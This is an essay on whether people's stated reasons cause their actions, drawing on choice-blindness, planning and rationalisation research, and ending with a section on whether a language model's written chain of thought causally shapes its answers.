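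The figures from these experiments all depend on what the experimenters did. When someone secretly swaps the photograph, people fail to notice at the time in 87% of cases, but we can infer little from that about how often they misdescribe their choices when nobody swaps anything. The stockings were identical, so anyone who cited a finer knit was bound to be wrong about them. In most shops the stockings differ, and a real difference in the knit could easily affect the choice more than which pair is on the right.

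The accuracy that Morris and colleagues found isn't a general rate either, because people seldom choose a home from a table of nine features, and the participants had little reason to be ashamed of liking a big kitchen. Morris and colleagues point out that people may be less accurate about social choices, where they may not want to know or admit their own biases.

To find out how often people are wrong about their reasons, researchers would need a representative sample of everyday acts and an independent way of knowing what caused each one. None of these experiments provides that. According to Gascón, even Nisbett, writing with Lee Ross in 1980, accepted that people's explanations of their behaviour are often accurate. His claim was about how people arrive at their explanations, and people who always inferred their reasons could still nearly always be right.

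The experiments are more useful for identifying when mistakes are likely. Ana isn't choosing between identical stockings. On Nisbett and Wilson's theory, people should be able to report a motive as noticeable and plausible as avoiding a disliked colleague. If she leaves it out, the likelier explanations are that she doesn't want to admit it, even to herself, or that it has become so habitual that she no longer notices it.

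## Does being conscious of a reason change what people do?

Even when people describe their motives accurately, one unconscious process could produce both the behaviour and the description. David Oakley and Peter Halligan, who also cite Libet's timings, think all human behaviour works this way.

### A rainbow and a shopping list

Oakley and Halligan (2017) argue in *Chasing the Rainbow* that unconscious brain systems do all of a person's perceiving, remembering, reasoning and deciding. A group of these systems, the Central Executive Structure, selects the few results that matter most to the current task and assembles them into a running account centred on the person, which they call the personal narrative. Ana's thought "I'll walk, I need the exercise" would be part of hers. In their view, awareness is real but only accompanies the narrative, as a rainbow accompanies sunlight passing through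 raindrops without affecting the rain.

Oakley and Halligan think the narrative evolved because people can share it. People can cooperate and predict one another's behaviour when they tell one another what they want and believe. On this account, the benefit comes from communicating the narrative, and being aware of it adds nothing.

The brain stores parts of the narrative in memory, where they become "an important reference point for future action". It also monitors what the person says aloud and corrects mistakes. Yet Oakley and Halligan maintain that the narrative plays no active role, because it has no processing capacity of its own. A shopping list has no processing capacity either, but it changes what people buy. If Ana remembers tomorrow that she thought she needed exercise, and this helps to get her out of the door, then today's thought is a cause of tomorrow's walk, though her awareness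 of the thought might still have no effect.

In *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine*, Halligan and Oakley (2021) compare awareness to digestion. They say that awareness has no function separate from the brain, just as no digestive process exists apart from the gut. But digestion has an effect, since it breaks down food. If awareness is something the brain does, as digestion is something the gut does, it can have effects too. The comparison supports only the claim that brain processes produce behaviour, which most of their opponents accept.

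### What people can do without awareness

Much of the evidence for the model consists of things people do without being aware of what guides them. Some patients with blindsight can follow a moving target with a finger or find their way down a cluttered corridor, although they report seeing nothing. Mathieson replies that they do so more slowly and less well than people with normal sight, which suggests that conscious sight contributes something. But as with Huxley's frogs, the injury destroyed brain tissue as well as awareness, so neither the patients' difficulties nor their successes show what awareness contributes.

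Oakley and Halligan also draw on hypnosis. If a hypnotist suggests that a pulley is lifting someone's hand, the hand may rise, and the person feels that something else is moving it. Their brain activity resembles that seen when a pulley really lifts the hand. These experiments are good evidence that people can produce a movement without feeling that they are producing it. However, the subjects usually hear the suggestion consciously and respond because they understand it. The experiments do not compare people who are aware of a reason with people who have the same reason but are unaware of it.

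The most ambitious evidence comes from research on complex unconscious processing. In 2013, the psychologist Ran Hassin proposed the "Yes It Can" principle, which holds that unconscious processes can perform every fundamental high-level function that conscious processes can, including pursuing goals and making decisions. Other psychologists dispute the principle. Mathieson accepts it for the sake of argument, but replies that even if unconscious processes can perform these functions, it doesn't follow that they always do.

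An epiphenomenalist might try to repair the argument by borrowing from Kim. If an unconscious process is sufficient for an act, the conscious process seems to play no part in causing it. But this works only if an unconscious process was actually operating and sufficient on that occasion, and Hassin's principle implies only that there could have been one. Hassin denies that his principle supports epiphenomenalism. He thinks conscious and unconscious processes differ in when and how they operate. For example, people sometimes learn complicated rules better unconsciously, but they respond better to a cue to switch tasks if they are conscious of it.

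Mathieson's reply shows that the inference from Hassin's principle fails. But to show that consciousness makes a difference, he needs experiments in which people's behaviour changes with what they are conscious of.

### Plans that name a time and place

Mathieson thinks psychologists have already done such experiments, in research that Peter Gollwitzer began in the 1990s. Gollwitzer distinguished a goal intention, which is an intention to achieve something, from an implementation intention, which is a plan of the form "when situation X arises, I will do Y". If Ana's goal intention is to walk more, her implementation intention might be "when I've washed up after breakfast, I'll put on my walking shoes".

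In one study, women set themselves the goal of examining their breasts for lumps during the following month. Among those who strongly intended to do it, 100% of the women who had also planned the details did so, compared with 53% of the women who had not. As Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) point out in *The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions*, the 100% figure leaves out women whose intentions were weak. Of all the women who made a plan, 64% carried out the examination.

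In another study, researchers encouraged some students to do 20 minutes of vigorous exercise in the coming week. Among students who received no encouragement, 29% did so. Giving students information about how exercise reduces the risk of heart disease raised the figure to 39%, and having them make a plan as well raised it to 91%. In a study of cervical screening that used medical records rather than women's own reports, 92% of the women who had planned how to make an appointment attended, compared with 69% of the others.

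Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (2006) pooled 94 tests of such plans. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) give the average effect, based on more than 8,000 people, as *d* = 0.65, which means the two groups' averages differed by 0.65 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people who have only the goal.

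Later estimates are lower. In *The when and how of planning*, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025) analysed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The Behavioral Scientist gives their overall average as 0.36 and their average for behaviour as 0.27. An effect of 0.27 would put the average planner ahead of about 61% of non-planners. Researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and one correction for this lowers the overall average to 0.15.

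Reviews of particular groups and habits show a similar but uneven decline. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* lists three earlier estimates for healthy eating, of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, the last of which fell to 0.12 after a correction for publication bias. These estimates also covered looser kinds of planning. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* reports an average of 0.31, which drops to 0.18 without the outliers but rises to 0.52 without the studies most at risk of bias. Plans probably help, but usually much less than the study of students' exercise suggests.

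Gollwitzer's explanation of why plans help slightly weakens the case for using them as evidence that conscious thought causes behaviour. He argues that making a plan takes conscious thought, but that afterwards the person notices the chosen situation more readily and it triggers the planned response automatically. In one experiment, people planned to tell an unfriendly experimenter what they thought of her. When her picture later flashed up too briefly for them to notice, they became quicker to respond to negative words and slower to respond to positive ones. People who had only the goal, without a plan, did not show this change. The plan could therefore start working without awareness of the situation, even if making it had required conscious thought.

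### Do intentions and reasons matter at all?

People who intend to do something are more likely to do it. Prestwich et al. (2015) report that intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour across 422 studies. But this is a correlation, and intentions and behaviour could have a common cause. For example, living beside a park and enjoying running may lead someone both to intend to run and to go running.

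In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in which a treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, the treatments changed intentions by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36, which amounts to about 3% of the variation in behaviour. The 28% comes from a correlation across people ranging from those with no intention to those with a firm one, whereas the treatments moved people only part of the way along that range, so the two percentages estimate different things. Still, the experiments suggest that intentions have less influence than the correlation implies.

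Even the smaller figure may not be due to intentions alone. A frightening talk about heart disease could strengthen someone's intention to exercise and also make them restless enough to go for a run. A strict intervention would change behaviour only through the intention, and it is hard to be sure that any talk or leaflet does that.

The study of students' exercise bears more directly on reasons. The information about heart disease gave the students a reason to exercise, but participation rose by only 10 percentage points. Adding a plan raised it by another 52. Plans seem to depend on reasons, though, so the small effect of the information doesn't mean that reasons hardly matter. In the first of their 2005 experiments, Sheeran and colleagues asked some of 85 students to write down where and when they would study over the next week. Planning made no detectable difference to students who intended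 to study little, and its benefit grew with the amount they intended to study. A week later, the planners did not intend to study more than the others did, so the plan apparently helped students act on their intentions without strengthening them.

### Conscious plans and conscious goals

Mathieson argues from these experiments that being conscious of an intention makes a difference. He imagines a man, Torn, who feels guilty about ignoring a homeless person outside his supermarket. Torn resolves that if he sees someone there next Saturday, he will offer them food or a drink, and he does. Mathieson finds it implausible that Torn would have been just as likely to do this, at that moment, if he had never consciously thought about it. He adds that everyone in the experiments who made a plan was conscious of making it, and that these people did better than the others.

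The women who had no plan also knew that they intended to examine their breasts, so being conscious of that intention cannot explain why the two groups behaved differently. The women with a plan had different thoughts, which specified when and where they would do the examination and linked a situation to the act. They may also have spent longer thinking about it.

The experiments therefore show that what people think beforehand matters. This counts against the idea that conscious planning merely accompanies behaviour, although an epiphenomenalist could say that the instruction to plan caused an unconscious plan, which then produced both the behaviour and the conscious thought. Mathieson objects that there is no evidence that people plan as effectively without being conscious of it. He is right, but the experiments he cites don't show that they plan less effectively, because none of the participants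 planned without being conscious of it.

The same problem affects many of the experiments that Roy Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Kathleen Vohs reviewed in 2011. These experiments randomly assigned people to think in different ways, such as practising mentally, planning, reasoning or imagining other people's points of view, and then measured what they did. The reviewers judged the evidence that conscious thought causes behaviour to be "profound, extensive, adaptive, multifaceted, and empirically strong". They also thought its effects are often indirect and delayed, and that nearly all behaviour comes from a mixture of conscious and unconscious processes. The review is strong evidence that thinking changes behaviour, but many of the experiments don't isolate the effect of being conscious of the thinking. If one group rehearses a speech mentally and the other doesn't, the groups differ in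 whether they rehearsed as well as in whether they were conscious of rehearsing.

The second experiment by Sheeran and colleagues comes closer to separating a goal from awareness of it. The researchers told students to solve visual puzzles as accurately as possible. Some students first made a plan to press the key as soon as they thought they had the answer, and others made an irrelevant plan. They then did a word search, which for half of them contained words such as "rapid", "swift" and "hasten", meant to activate a goal of answering quickly without the students noticing. The researchers excluded three students who suspected a connection and two who were extremely slow, leaving 40.

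| Words in the puzzle | Average time per puzzle with an irrelevant plan | Average time per puzzle with a plan to answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6.1 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| About speed | 6.6 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The plan had a clear effect only when the word search had contained words about speed. If the researchers' explanation is right, a goal can affect how someone carries out a plan even if the person doesn't know they have the goal, though all the students were conscious of their plans. The groups were also small, and other researchers have failed to reproduce some earlier results that relied on similar word puzzles. No students were openly told to be quick, so the experiment can't show whether awareness of the goal would have helped.

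To isolate the effect of awareness, researchers would need two groups with the same plan and the same desire to carry it out, with only one group aware of the plan. They might ask everyone to plan to put on their walking shoes when an alarm rings, then make half of them forget making the plan. Hypnosis might do this, since Oakley and Halligan mention that people can respond to a suggestion without remembering where it came from. Before the alarm rang, the researchers would have to check that the idea of an alarm brought walking to mind equally quickly in both groups, because the suggestion to forget might have weakened the plan itself.

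If the people who remembered the plan then walked more often, their awareness of it probably contributed. If both groups walked equally often, awareness wasn't needed at that stage, although it might still have been needed to make the plan. Researchers could also test what happens when the alarm fails to ring. Someone who remembered the plan might look at the clock and set out anyway, while someone who had forgotten it might stay at home. Access consciousness probably helps most in such cases, because it makes a plan available for reasoning about circumstances the plan did not mention.

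### Is access consciousness only a name?

Mathieson claims only that access consciousness affects behaviour. Following the philosopher Daniel Stoljar, he holds that a mental state is access conscious if its usual role is enhanced, meaning that it is more likely to have its effects, has a wider range of them, and is more likely to involve attention. Mathieson argues that it is incoherent to object that this is a kind of information processing that could go on unconsciously, because to be access conscious is to have an enhanced role.

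But if access-conscious plans are by definition more likely to have their effects, we don't need a study of breast examinations to establish this, and no study could have shown otherwise. Mathieson warns against defining phenomenal consciousness as having no effects before anyone has looked at the evidence, and defining access consciousness as having effects makes the same mistake.

He could avoid it by identifying access-conscious states in some other way, such as by whether people can report them. We could then test whether reportable plans also guide behaviour better, and sometimes they might not. A practised typist may be unable to say where the letters are on the keyboard, and may type worse when trying to think about it.

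Halligan and Oakley explicitly deny that either phenomenal or access consciousness has executive functions, so it doesn't help them to restrict the word "consciousness" to felt experience, as some critics still will. Access consciousness is availability for guiding speech, reasoning and action, so it is hard to see how it could make no difference to any of them. If Halligan and Oakley mean that brain systems provide this availability, Mathieson can agree.

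Philosophers call a third kind of consciousness higher-order. A state is conscious in this sense if the person is aware, through introspection, of being in it. A woman planning a breast examination may think about the examination and about Tuesday morning without thinking about her own intention. But Ana can't sincerely tell her friend that she walks because she wants exercise unless she knows that she wants it. The philosopher David Rosenthal, whom Halligan and Oakley quote, thinks that awareness of one's own mental states has effects, but that they are too varied and slight to be reliably useful. Experiments on planning don't test this, because they don't vary whether people notice their intentions.

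### Telling oneself to walk

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues, most fully in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), that people are directly conscious only of thoughts with a sensory form, such as mental images and inner speech. On his view, they know about their own decisions and judgements only by interpreting this material, along with their behaviour and circumstances. He cites confabulation as evidence, since people can misinterpret themselves in the same ways they misinterpret others.

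Suppose that Ana says to herself, "I'll walk tomorrow". She is conscious of the sentence, but Carruthers denies that it is a decision. A decision is supposed to settle what to do, so that no further reasoning is needed about whether to do it. The sentence doesn't settle anything by itself, because Ana could also say it to herself while rehearsing a line from a play. It leads her to walk only if she interprets it as a commitment and wants to keep that commitment, and she isn't conscious of these further steps. If they include a real decision, that decision is unconscious.

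Carruthers's view is easy to confuse with Oakley and Halligan's, but it is not epiphenomenalism, because in his account the inner sentence is part of a causal chain. Without it, Ana might have taken the bus. The view also fits the research on planning fairly well. In the puzzle experiment, the students made their plans by telling themselves a sentence, and the analysis of 642 tests found larger effects when people rehearsed their plans. We would expect this if people can influence themselves by talking to themselves, though it doesn't show that the interpretation Carruthers describes takes place.

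One could accept all these steps and still call Ana's decision conscious. When she promises a friend that she will come to dinner, her words bind her only because both of them understand what promising is, but she still makes the promise by speaking. Keith Frankish defends a similar view of conscious thought, on which saying something to oneself can count as making up one's mind if one treats it as a commitment. Carruthers would reply that the words then settle the matter only if Ana wants to stick to them, whereas a decision should settle it without a further desire. That requirement seems too strict, since people often make decisions and then have to find the will to keep them.

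The disagreement is partly about the word "decision". Both philosophers accept that the conscious sentence can have effects, which matters more for Ana's stated reason. If she tells herself every evening that she will walk for the exercise, the thought may help get her out in the morning, even if it first appealed to her because she dreaded meeting her colleague on the bus.

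## What do reasons given after the act do?

A reason that first occurs to someone after they act cannot have caused the act. Suppose Ana walked to work one day to avoid a colleague. When a friend later asked why she had walked, she only then thought of exercise and gave that as her reason. The thought of exercise did not cause that walk, but giving it as her reason could affect whether she walks again.

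### Reasons for other people

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people evolved the ability to give reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, and only secondarily to work out alone what to do. On their theory, intuition produces most decisions, and people usually look for reasons later.

People who answer a question correctly may work out their reasons only afterwards. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, although 10 seems right at first. In a commentary published with Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020), Wim De Neys describes experiments in which people had to answer such puzzles immediately and then had time to reconsider. Those who reasoned well had often given the correct answer immediately, but they struggled to explain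 it until they had thought for longer.

Gascón argues, citing Mercier's own experiments, that the reasons people give can influence what they do even if reasons are mainly for an audience. People solve logical puzzles better when they can argue about them in groups, and Trouche, Sander and Mercier showed in 2014 that this was mainly because of the arguments themselves, rather than the confidence of the people who made them. Gascón concludes that when a good argument leads someone to change an answer, the argument is that person's motivating reason for the new answer.

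This is a good reply to anyone who thinks reasons never change minds. But it concerns arguments people heard before they settled on an answer, so it doesn't show that the reasons people give after acting influenced the act.

The need to justify a choice can also influence it in advance. Mercier and Sperber think that people with weak or conflicting intuitions tend to choose whatever they can most easily justify. In a 2000 study by Briley and colleagues, asking people to give reasons for their choices made those in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and those in the United States less likely to, in line with what each culture values.

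Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel, who also commented on Cushman's article, give the example of Dana, whose newsagent hands her $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that he sold her a damp newspaper last week, so it is only fair to keep the money. Her real motive is self-interest, and she would think it wrong if anyone else did the same. But if she had been unable to think of an excuse, she might have handed the money back. So the excuse may be one of the causes of her keeping the money, even though it isn't why she wants it.

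Because people are unreliable about their motives, Gascón suggests judging a justification mainly by whether it is true and whether the person applies it consistently. If a man says he helped someone out of kindness, we can see whether he also helps when he has nothing to gain. Gascón presents this as a way to assess justifications without looking into motives, but checking whether the man helps without a benefit also tests his motive.

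### Learning from a flinch

The psychologist Fiery Cushman thinks that rationalisation also benefits the person who does it. Instincts, habits and social norms can guide behaviour without reasoning about its consequences, but they usually lead people to act sensibly because evolution, experience and culture have shaped them. According to Cushman, people can learn from such an act by working out which beliefs and desires would have made it rational and adopting them. He calls this a "useful fiction" because the explanation of the act is false but the new belief may well be true.

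One of his examples is a woman who knows nothing about snakes and instinctively recoils from one:

1. Her instinct makes her jump back. She has no belief that snakes are dangerous.
2. She wonders why she jumped, and treats the jump as something she chose to do.
3. She looks for a belief that would have made the jump sensible and that fits with what else she knows. "Snakes shoot crossbows" would explain it as well as "snakes bite", but she knows that animals can't use crossbows.
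4. She comes to believe that snakes bite. She can now warn a child about them, which her instinct to recoil would not have led her to do.

Cushman compares the third step to Bayesian inference. If *a* is the act, *b* the person's beliefs and *d* their desires, then

P(*d*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *d*, *b*) × P(*d*, *b*)

An explanation is more probable the better it predicts the act and the more plausible it was to begin with. Suppose the woman initially thinks there is a 30% chance that she considers snakes dangerous and a 70% chance that she considers them harmless. She also thinks she would jump back 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. After jumping, she should put the chance that she considers snakes dangerous at 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. Cushman claims only that simpler mental processes may give roughly the same result, not that people do this calculation.

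Another of Cushman's examples is less convincing. During pregnancy, women in Fiji avoid certain kinds of seafood, many of which contain toxins. Cushman suggests that they are simply following a taboo, and that a woman who rationalised this could discover that the seafood is dangerous. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer point out that most of the women in the original study already believed the seafood could harm their babies. The women could have formed this belief by rationalising the taboo, but the study doesn't show that they did.

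Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka object that rationalisation could make people give an instinct too much weight. Suppose an instinct leads someone to walk the dog along the road instead of the river, and they conclude that they must be afraid of the river. The next day, the instinct is still there and the fear adds to it. If they rationalise each time, the fear could keep growing. The objection seems right when the instinct and the new belief bear on the same choice. It matters less when the belief applies to a situation that the instinct doesn't cover, such as warning a child.

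Jake Quilty-Dunn's objection is harder to answer. He argues that people rationalise to protect their good opinion of themselves, and so may adopt beliefs that the act gives them no grounds for. In a study he cites, people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to think that cows have emotions than people who had just eaten cashews. Believing that cows feel little would make eating beef more reasonable, just as believing that snakes bite would make jumping back more reasonable, but the fact that someone ate beef is no evidence of what cows feel.

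Cushman accepts that rationalisation sometimes misleads people, and claims only that it is beneficial on average. This is an empirical claim, and Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle complain that he offers surprisingly little evidence for it. But even if Quilty-Dunn is right about why people rationalise, the reasons they invent can still affect what they do. A meat-eater who decides that cows feel little, for example, may go on eating beef for that reason.

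### Defending an answer one never gave

People who say they care about exercise may already have been likely to walk more, so we can't tell what a stated reason does just by checking whether people act on it. Choice blindness experiments can avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which choice people end up defending. In the original experiment, people defended their supposed preference for a face they had rejected. In later studies, people became more likely to choose the rejected face when they saw the pair again. Taya and colleagues found a similar change in preferences in 2014, but it had disappeared a week later.

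Political attitudes seem to shift for longer. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in Sweden, with 140 and 232 people. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 policies from 0 to 100. One policy, for example, was to put the state back in charge of schools. The experimenter then went over four of their answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the other side of the scale, so that someone who had opposed a policy now appeared to support it. Half the participants only read out each answer and said what it meant, while the others also explained why they held that view. Everyone could correct an answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the policies again on paper a few minutes later and after about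 a week.

Altering an answer moved people's later ratings an average of about 12 or 13 points towards the false answer, compared with policies where the tablet had left their answers alone. A week later the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. These averages include the false answers that people had corrected, which had little effect. When people had accepted a false answer, they were still on its side of the scale a week later 41% of the time in the first experiment and 47% in the second. When their answers had not been altered, they had changed sides 12% and 17% of the time.

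Among people who accepted a false answer, the two experiments together suggest an immediate shift of about 30 points for those who defended it and about 20 for those who did not. A week later, the shifts were about 20 and 10. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that inventing reasons greatly increased the change.

But this comparison may be misleading. People who had to give reasons corrected more of the false answers than people who did not, 53% against 44% in the first experiment and 56% against 46% in the second. Perhaps trying to defend a false answer helped people with firm views to notice the mistake. If so, those who accepted and defended a false answer would have started with weaker views and been easier to move. Across all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, giving reasons added only about 3 points in each experiment, which could be due to chance. People who spoke for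 longer in defence of a false answer also did not move further towards it.

So there is good evidence that people's attitudes shift when they accept a false account of what they think, and weaker evidence that defending the account makes the shift larger. Other research suggests that choosing, or believing that one has chosen, can be enough to shift attitudes. Capuchin monkeys, which don't state reasons, like a treat less after rejecting it. Tali Sharot and colleagues led people to believe they had made an unconscious choice between two holiday destinations, and people then rated the "chosen" one higher. In a later study, this effect lasted two to three years. But Dahl and Waltzer calculate that in the earlier study the average rating of the "chosen" destination rose by only 0.08 on a six-point scale.

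### Living up to an explanation

Some philosophers think people act so as to fit the accounts they give of themselves. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), J. David Velleman imagines walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly having no idea what he is doing there. He would stop until he remembered. Velleman takes this as a sign that people want to understand what they are doing while they do it. The easiest way to satisfy this desire is to do what already makes sense to them, given what they believe about themselves.

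Velleman concludes that an intention is a kind of belief that makes itself true. Ana expects to walk tomorrow, and the expectation helps bring the walk about because she wants her behaviour to make sense to her. An explanation of something she has already done can work in the same way. If she thinks of herself as someone who exercises, walking fits that description, while taking the bus would need explaining. Her desire to make sense to herself adds to her other motives, strengthening those that fit the description.

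Velleman later used this idea to answer Daniel Dennett, who had compared the self to a character in a story the brain makes up. Velleman agrees that people make up stories about themselves, but points out that they can also act them out. Unlike a novelist writing about a character's adventures, Ana can make her story about exercising true by doing it.

Victoria McGeer gives other people a larger role. In "The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology" (2007), she argues that children learn both to interpret others in terms of beliefs, desires and reasons and to behave in ways that others can interpret. When Ana tells her friend that she walks for the exercise, she therefore reports a fact about herself and also takes on a responsibility to act accordingly or explain why she hasn't. If she takes the bus every day for the next month, her friend can fairly ask why. On this view, people can speak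 with authority about their own minds partly because they can make what they say come true, even if they are poor observers of what causes their behaviour.

In their reply to Cushman, Sacha Altay and Mercier give an account close to McGeer's. They think that someone who offers a reason tells the listener that they share the listener's values, acted on those values, and will go on doing so. Without this last commitment, the reason would do little for the speaker's reputation, and people who break the commitment lose others' trust. Altay and Mercier cite evidence that people are less likely to rationalise their private actions than their public ones. This favours McGeer over Velleman, since the desire to understand oneself should operate whether or not anyone is watching. But Velleman could reply that people think harder about how to describe themselves when they have an audience.

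Neither account implies that living up to a description is good for people. Jason D'Cruz describes a scientist whose colleagues warn her that her research is unsound. She decides that they can't grasp how original it is, so she carries on even when her career is at risk. Her explanation influences what she does, but she would be better off without it.

### Ana's second walk

Suppose Ana takes a walk to avoid a colleague but tells her friend that she walks for the exercise. The next day, the colleague leaves the company. Ana no longer has anyone to avoid, but she has called herself someone who exercises and has begun to see herself that way. She therefore walks again the following week, this time for the reason she gave her friend.

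Her answer to her friend has changed her motives, so whether she keeps walking after her colleague leaves is a less reliable test of why she first walked. If she does keep walking, an observer will naturally but wrongly conclude that she was walking for the exercise all along. To find out her original reason, one would have to remove the colleague before anyone asked her to explain herself.

It also matters how her answer led to the second walk. It may have made her want exercise, in which case she now walks for the exercise. Or she may only want to look consistent to her friend, in which case "for the exercise" is still false, even though saying it has affected what she does. If she would go back to taking the bus as soon as her friend moved away, the second explanation is more likely.

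Adina Roskies sees a problem with Cushman's description of rationalisation as a fiction. If the reasons people invent cause their later acts, people who cite those reasons for those acts will often be right. In Ana's case, "I walk for the exercise" could be a fiction in the first week and accurate after that.

An epiphenomenalist might say that some unconscious process produced both Ana's answer and her second walk. The political experiments count against this kind of explanation because the tablet altered randomly selected answers, so nothing already in people's minds could have produced both the false answers and the later shift towards them. However, the experiments measured attitudes, not behaviour, and lasted only a week.

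Evidence from everyday life is much thinner. Strandberg, in *The malleability of political attitudes*, describes similar studies carried out close to real elections, but these measured voting intentions rather than votes. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* followed behaviour for longer, after researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A minority came to believe it, and they ate less egg salad, even four months later. However, this change came from a false belief about the past, not from a reason that people had given for something they did.

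Gascón mentions interviews with people who took between four and nine years to change their minds about important social or political issues. So Ana may need to do more than tell one friend that she walks for the exercise before exercise becomes her reason for walking.

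## Does an AI model's written reasoning cause its answer?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out reasoning before it answers. Researchers can delete, alter or cut short that reasoning, then let the model continue from there to see whether its answer changes. This is close to replacing one of Ana's thoughts and seeing whether she still walks to work, which nobody can do.

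A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given all the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. When the model reaches its answer, the text so far includes both the question and the chain of thought, so either can affect the answer.

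The chain of thought need not affect the answer, though. The question is still in the text, and the model may be able to answer from that alone, as most adults can add 7 and 5 without the working they might show a child. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues pointed out that reasoning does not cause an answer just by coming before it. The question could produce both separately, in a common-cause structure like the one Huxley proposed for the greyhound.

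Models often do better when they write out their reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, report that Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, solved 65% of a set of logic puzzles when it had to answer immediately and 90% when it reasoned first. The text may help for reasons other than its meaning, since each extra token gives the model another round of calculation before it has to answer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, mention an experiment in which filler tokens replaced reasoning steps in solving algorithmic tasks. If a chain of thought helped only through extra calculation, its meaning would play no part in producing the answer, just as the meaning of the soprano's song played no part in breaking the window.

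### Corrupting the working

To find out whether the content matters, researchers have to change it. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) used two interventions to test whether a model's reasoning causes its answer (a causal chain) or the instruction causes both (a common cause). One intervention corrupted the reasoning and kept the instruction the same. The other kept the reasoning the same and added a misleading remark to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In the original version of the test, Bao and colleagues corrupted arithmetic by replacing numbers with random digits, and corrupted logical arguments by negating the last third of the statements.

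Fu and colleagues measured each effect as a share of the largest effect possible:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

For example, DeepSeek-R1 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, but only 65.2% of the time after the researchers corrupted its written working. The effect, measured as the relative fall in accuracy, was (0.99 − 0.652) ÷ 0.99, or 34.1%.

The contrast was sharpest for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Corrupting its reasoning had 95.3% of the possible effect when it multiplied three-digit numbers, but only 0.6% when it added nine-digit numbers. With corrupted reasoning, it got 4% of the products and 99.4% of the sums right. The misleading remark had the opposite pattern, with an effect of 17.4% on addition and only 1.2% on multiplication, a figure that could be due to chance. So GPT-4's answers to multiplication problems depended on its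 reasoning, as in a causal chain. For addition, the reasoning looks like an epiphenomenon, since the misleading remark changed far more answers than corrupting the reasoning did.

GPT-4 is far behind current models, so these figures are out of date. Fu and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), one such model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. The table shows how often each causal structure occurred in five ordinary models and five reasoning models, each tested on six tasks.

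| Structure | Does corrupted reasoning change answers? | Does a misleading remark change answers? | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | 30% | 63% |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 20% | 3% |
| Both influences | Yes | Yes | 23% | 30% |
| Neither influence | No | No | 27% | 3% |

Corrupting the reasoning therefore changed answers in 93% of cases for reasoning models, compared with 53% for ordinary ones. The categories are rather crude, because Fu and colleagues count an influence only if it is statistically significant. On one logic task with only 204 problems, corrupting GPT-4's reasoning had an effect of 7.1%, which they counted as no effect. Corrupting DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on addition had an effect of 72.1%, but they did not classify the case as a "causal chain" because the misleading remark also had a significant effect, of 1.8%.

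DeepSeek-R1 writes long, exploratory thinking and then a shorter explanation. Corrupting the thinking had no significant effect on any task, while corrupting the explanation had effects of 8.3% to 72.1%. This does not show that the thinking has no effect on the answer, because the researchers left the explanation intact when they corrupted the thinking. If the thinking shapes the explanation and the explanation determines the answer, this test would not detect the thinking's contribution. Similarly, if we compared only days on which Ana wanted exercise equally, a bad report from the doctor might seem to have no effect on whether she walks.

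### What reinforcement learning changed

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two groups to reinforcement learning. In the version they studied, a model attempts many problems and receives a reward whenever a program confirms that its final answer is correct. When they trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct this way, the number of tasks on which it had a causal chain rose from one to four out of six. Models trained to imitate another model's reasoning did no better than an ordinary model trained to follow instructions.

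They conclude that reinforcement learning weakens irrelevant influences and strengthens the link between the reasoning and the answer. Their figures for this model support only the first claim. The average effect of corrupting its reasoning fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%, so its answers had not become more dependent on the reasoning. Three tasks moved into the "causal chain" category because the misleading remark lost its influence on them. Its effect fell from 13.1% to 0% on one task, from 11.2% to 1.5% on another, and from 3.1% to 1.9% on the third.

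The second half has better support from a version of the model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In that version, reinforcement learning raised the average effect of corrupting the reasoning from about 41% to about 65%. Most of the increase came from arithmetic, and for addition the effect rose from 5% to 98%. So reinforcement learning can make answers depend more on the reasoning, but it may not do so if they already depend on it heavily.

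### When a model meets a planted mistake

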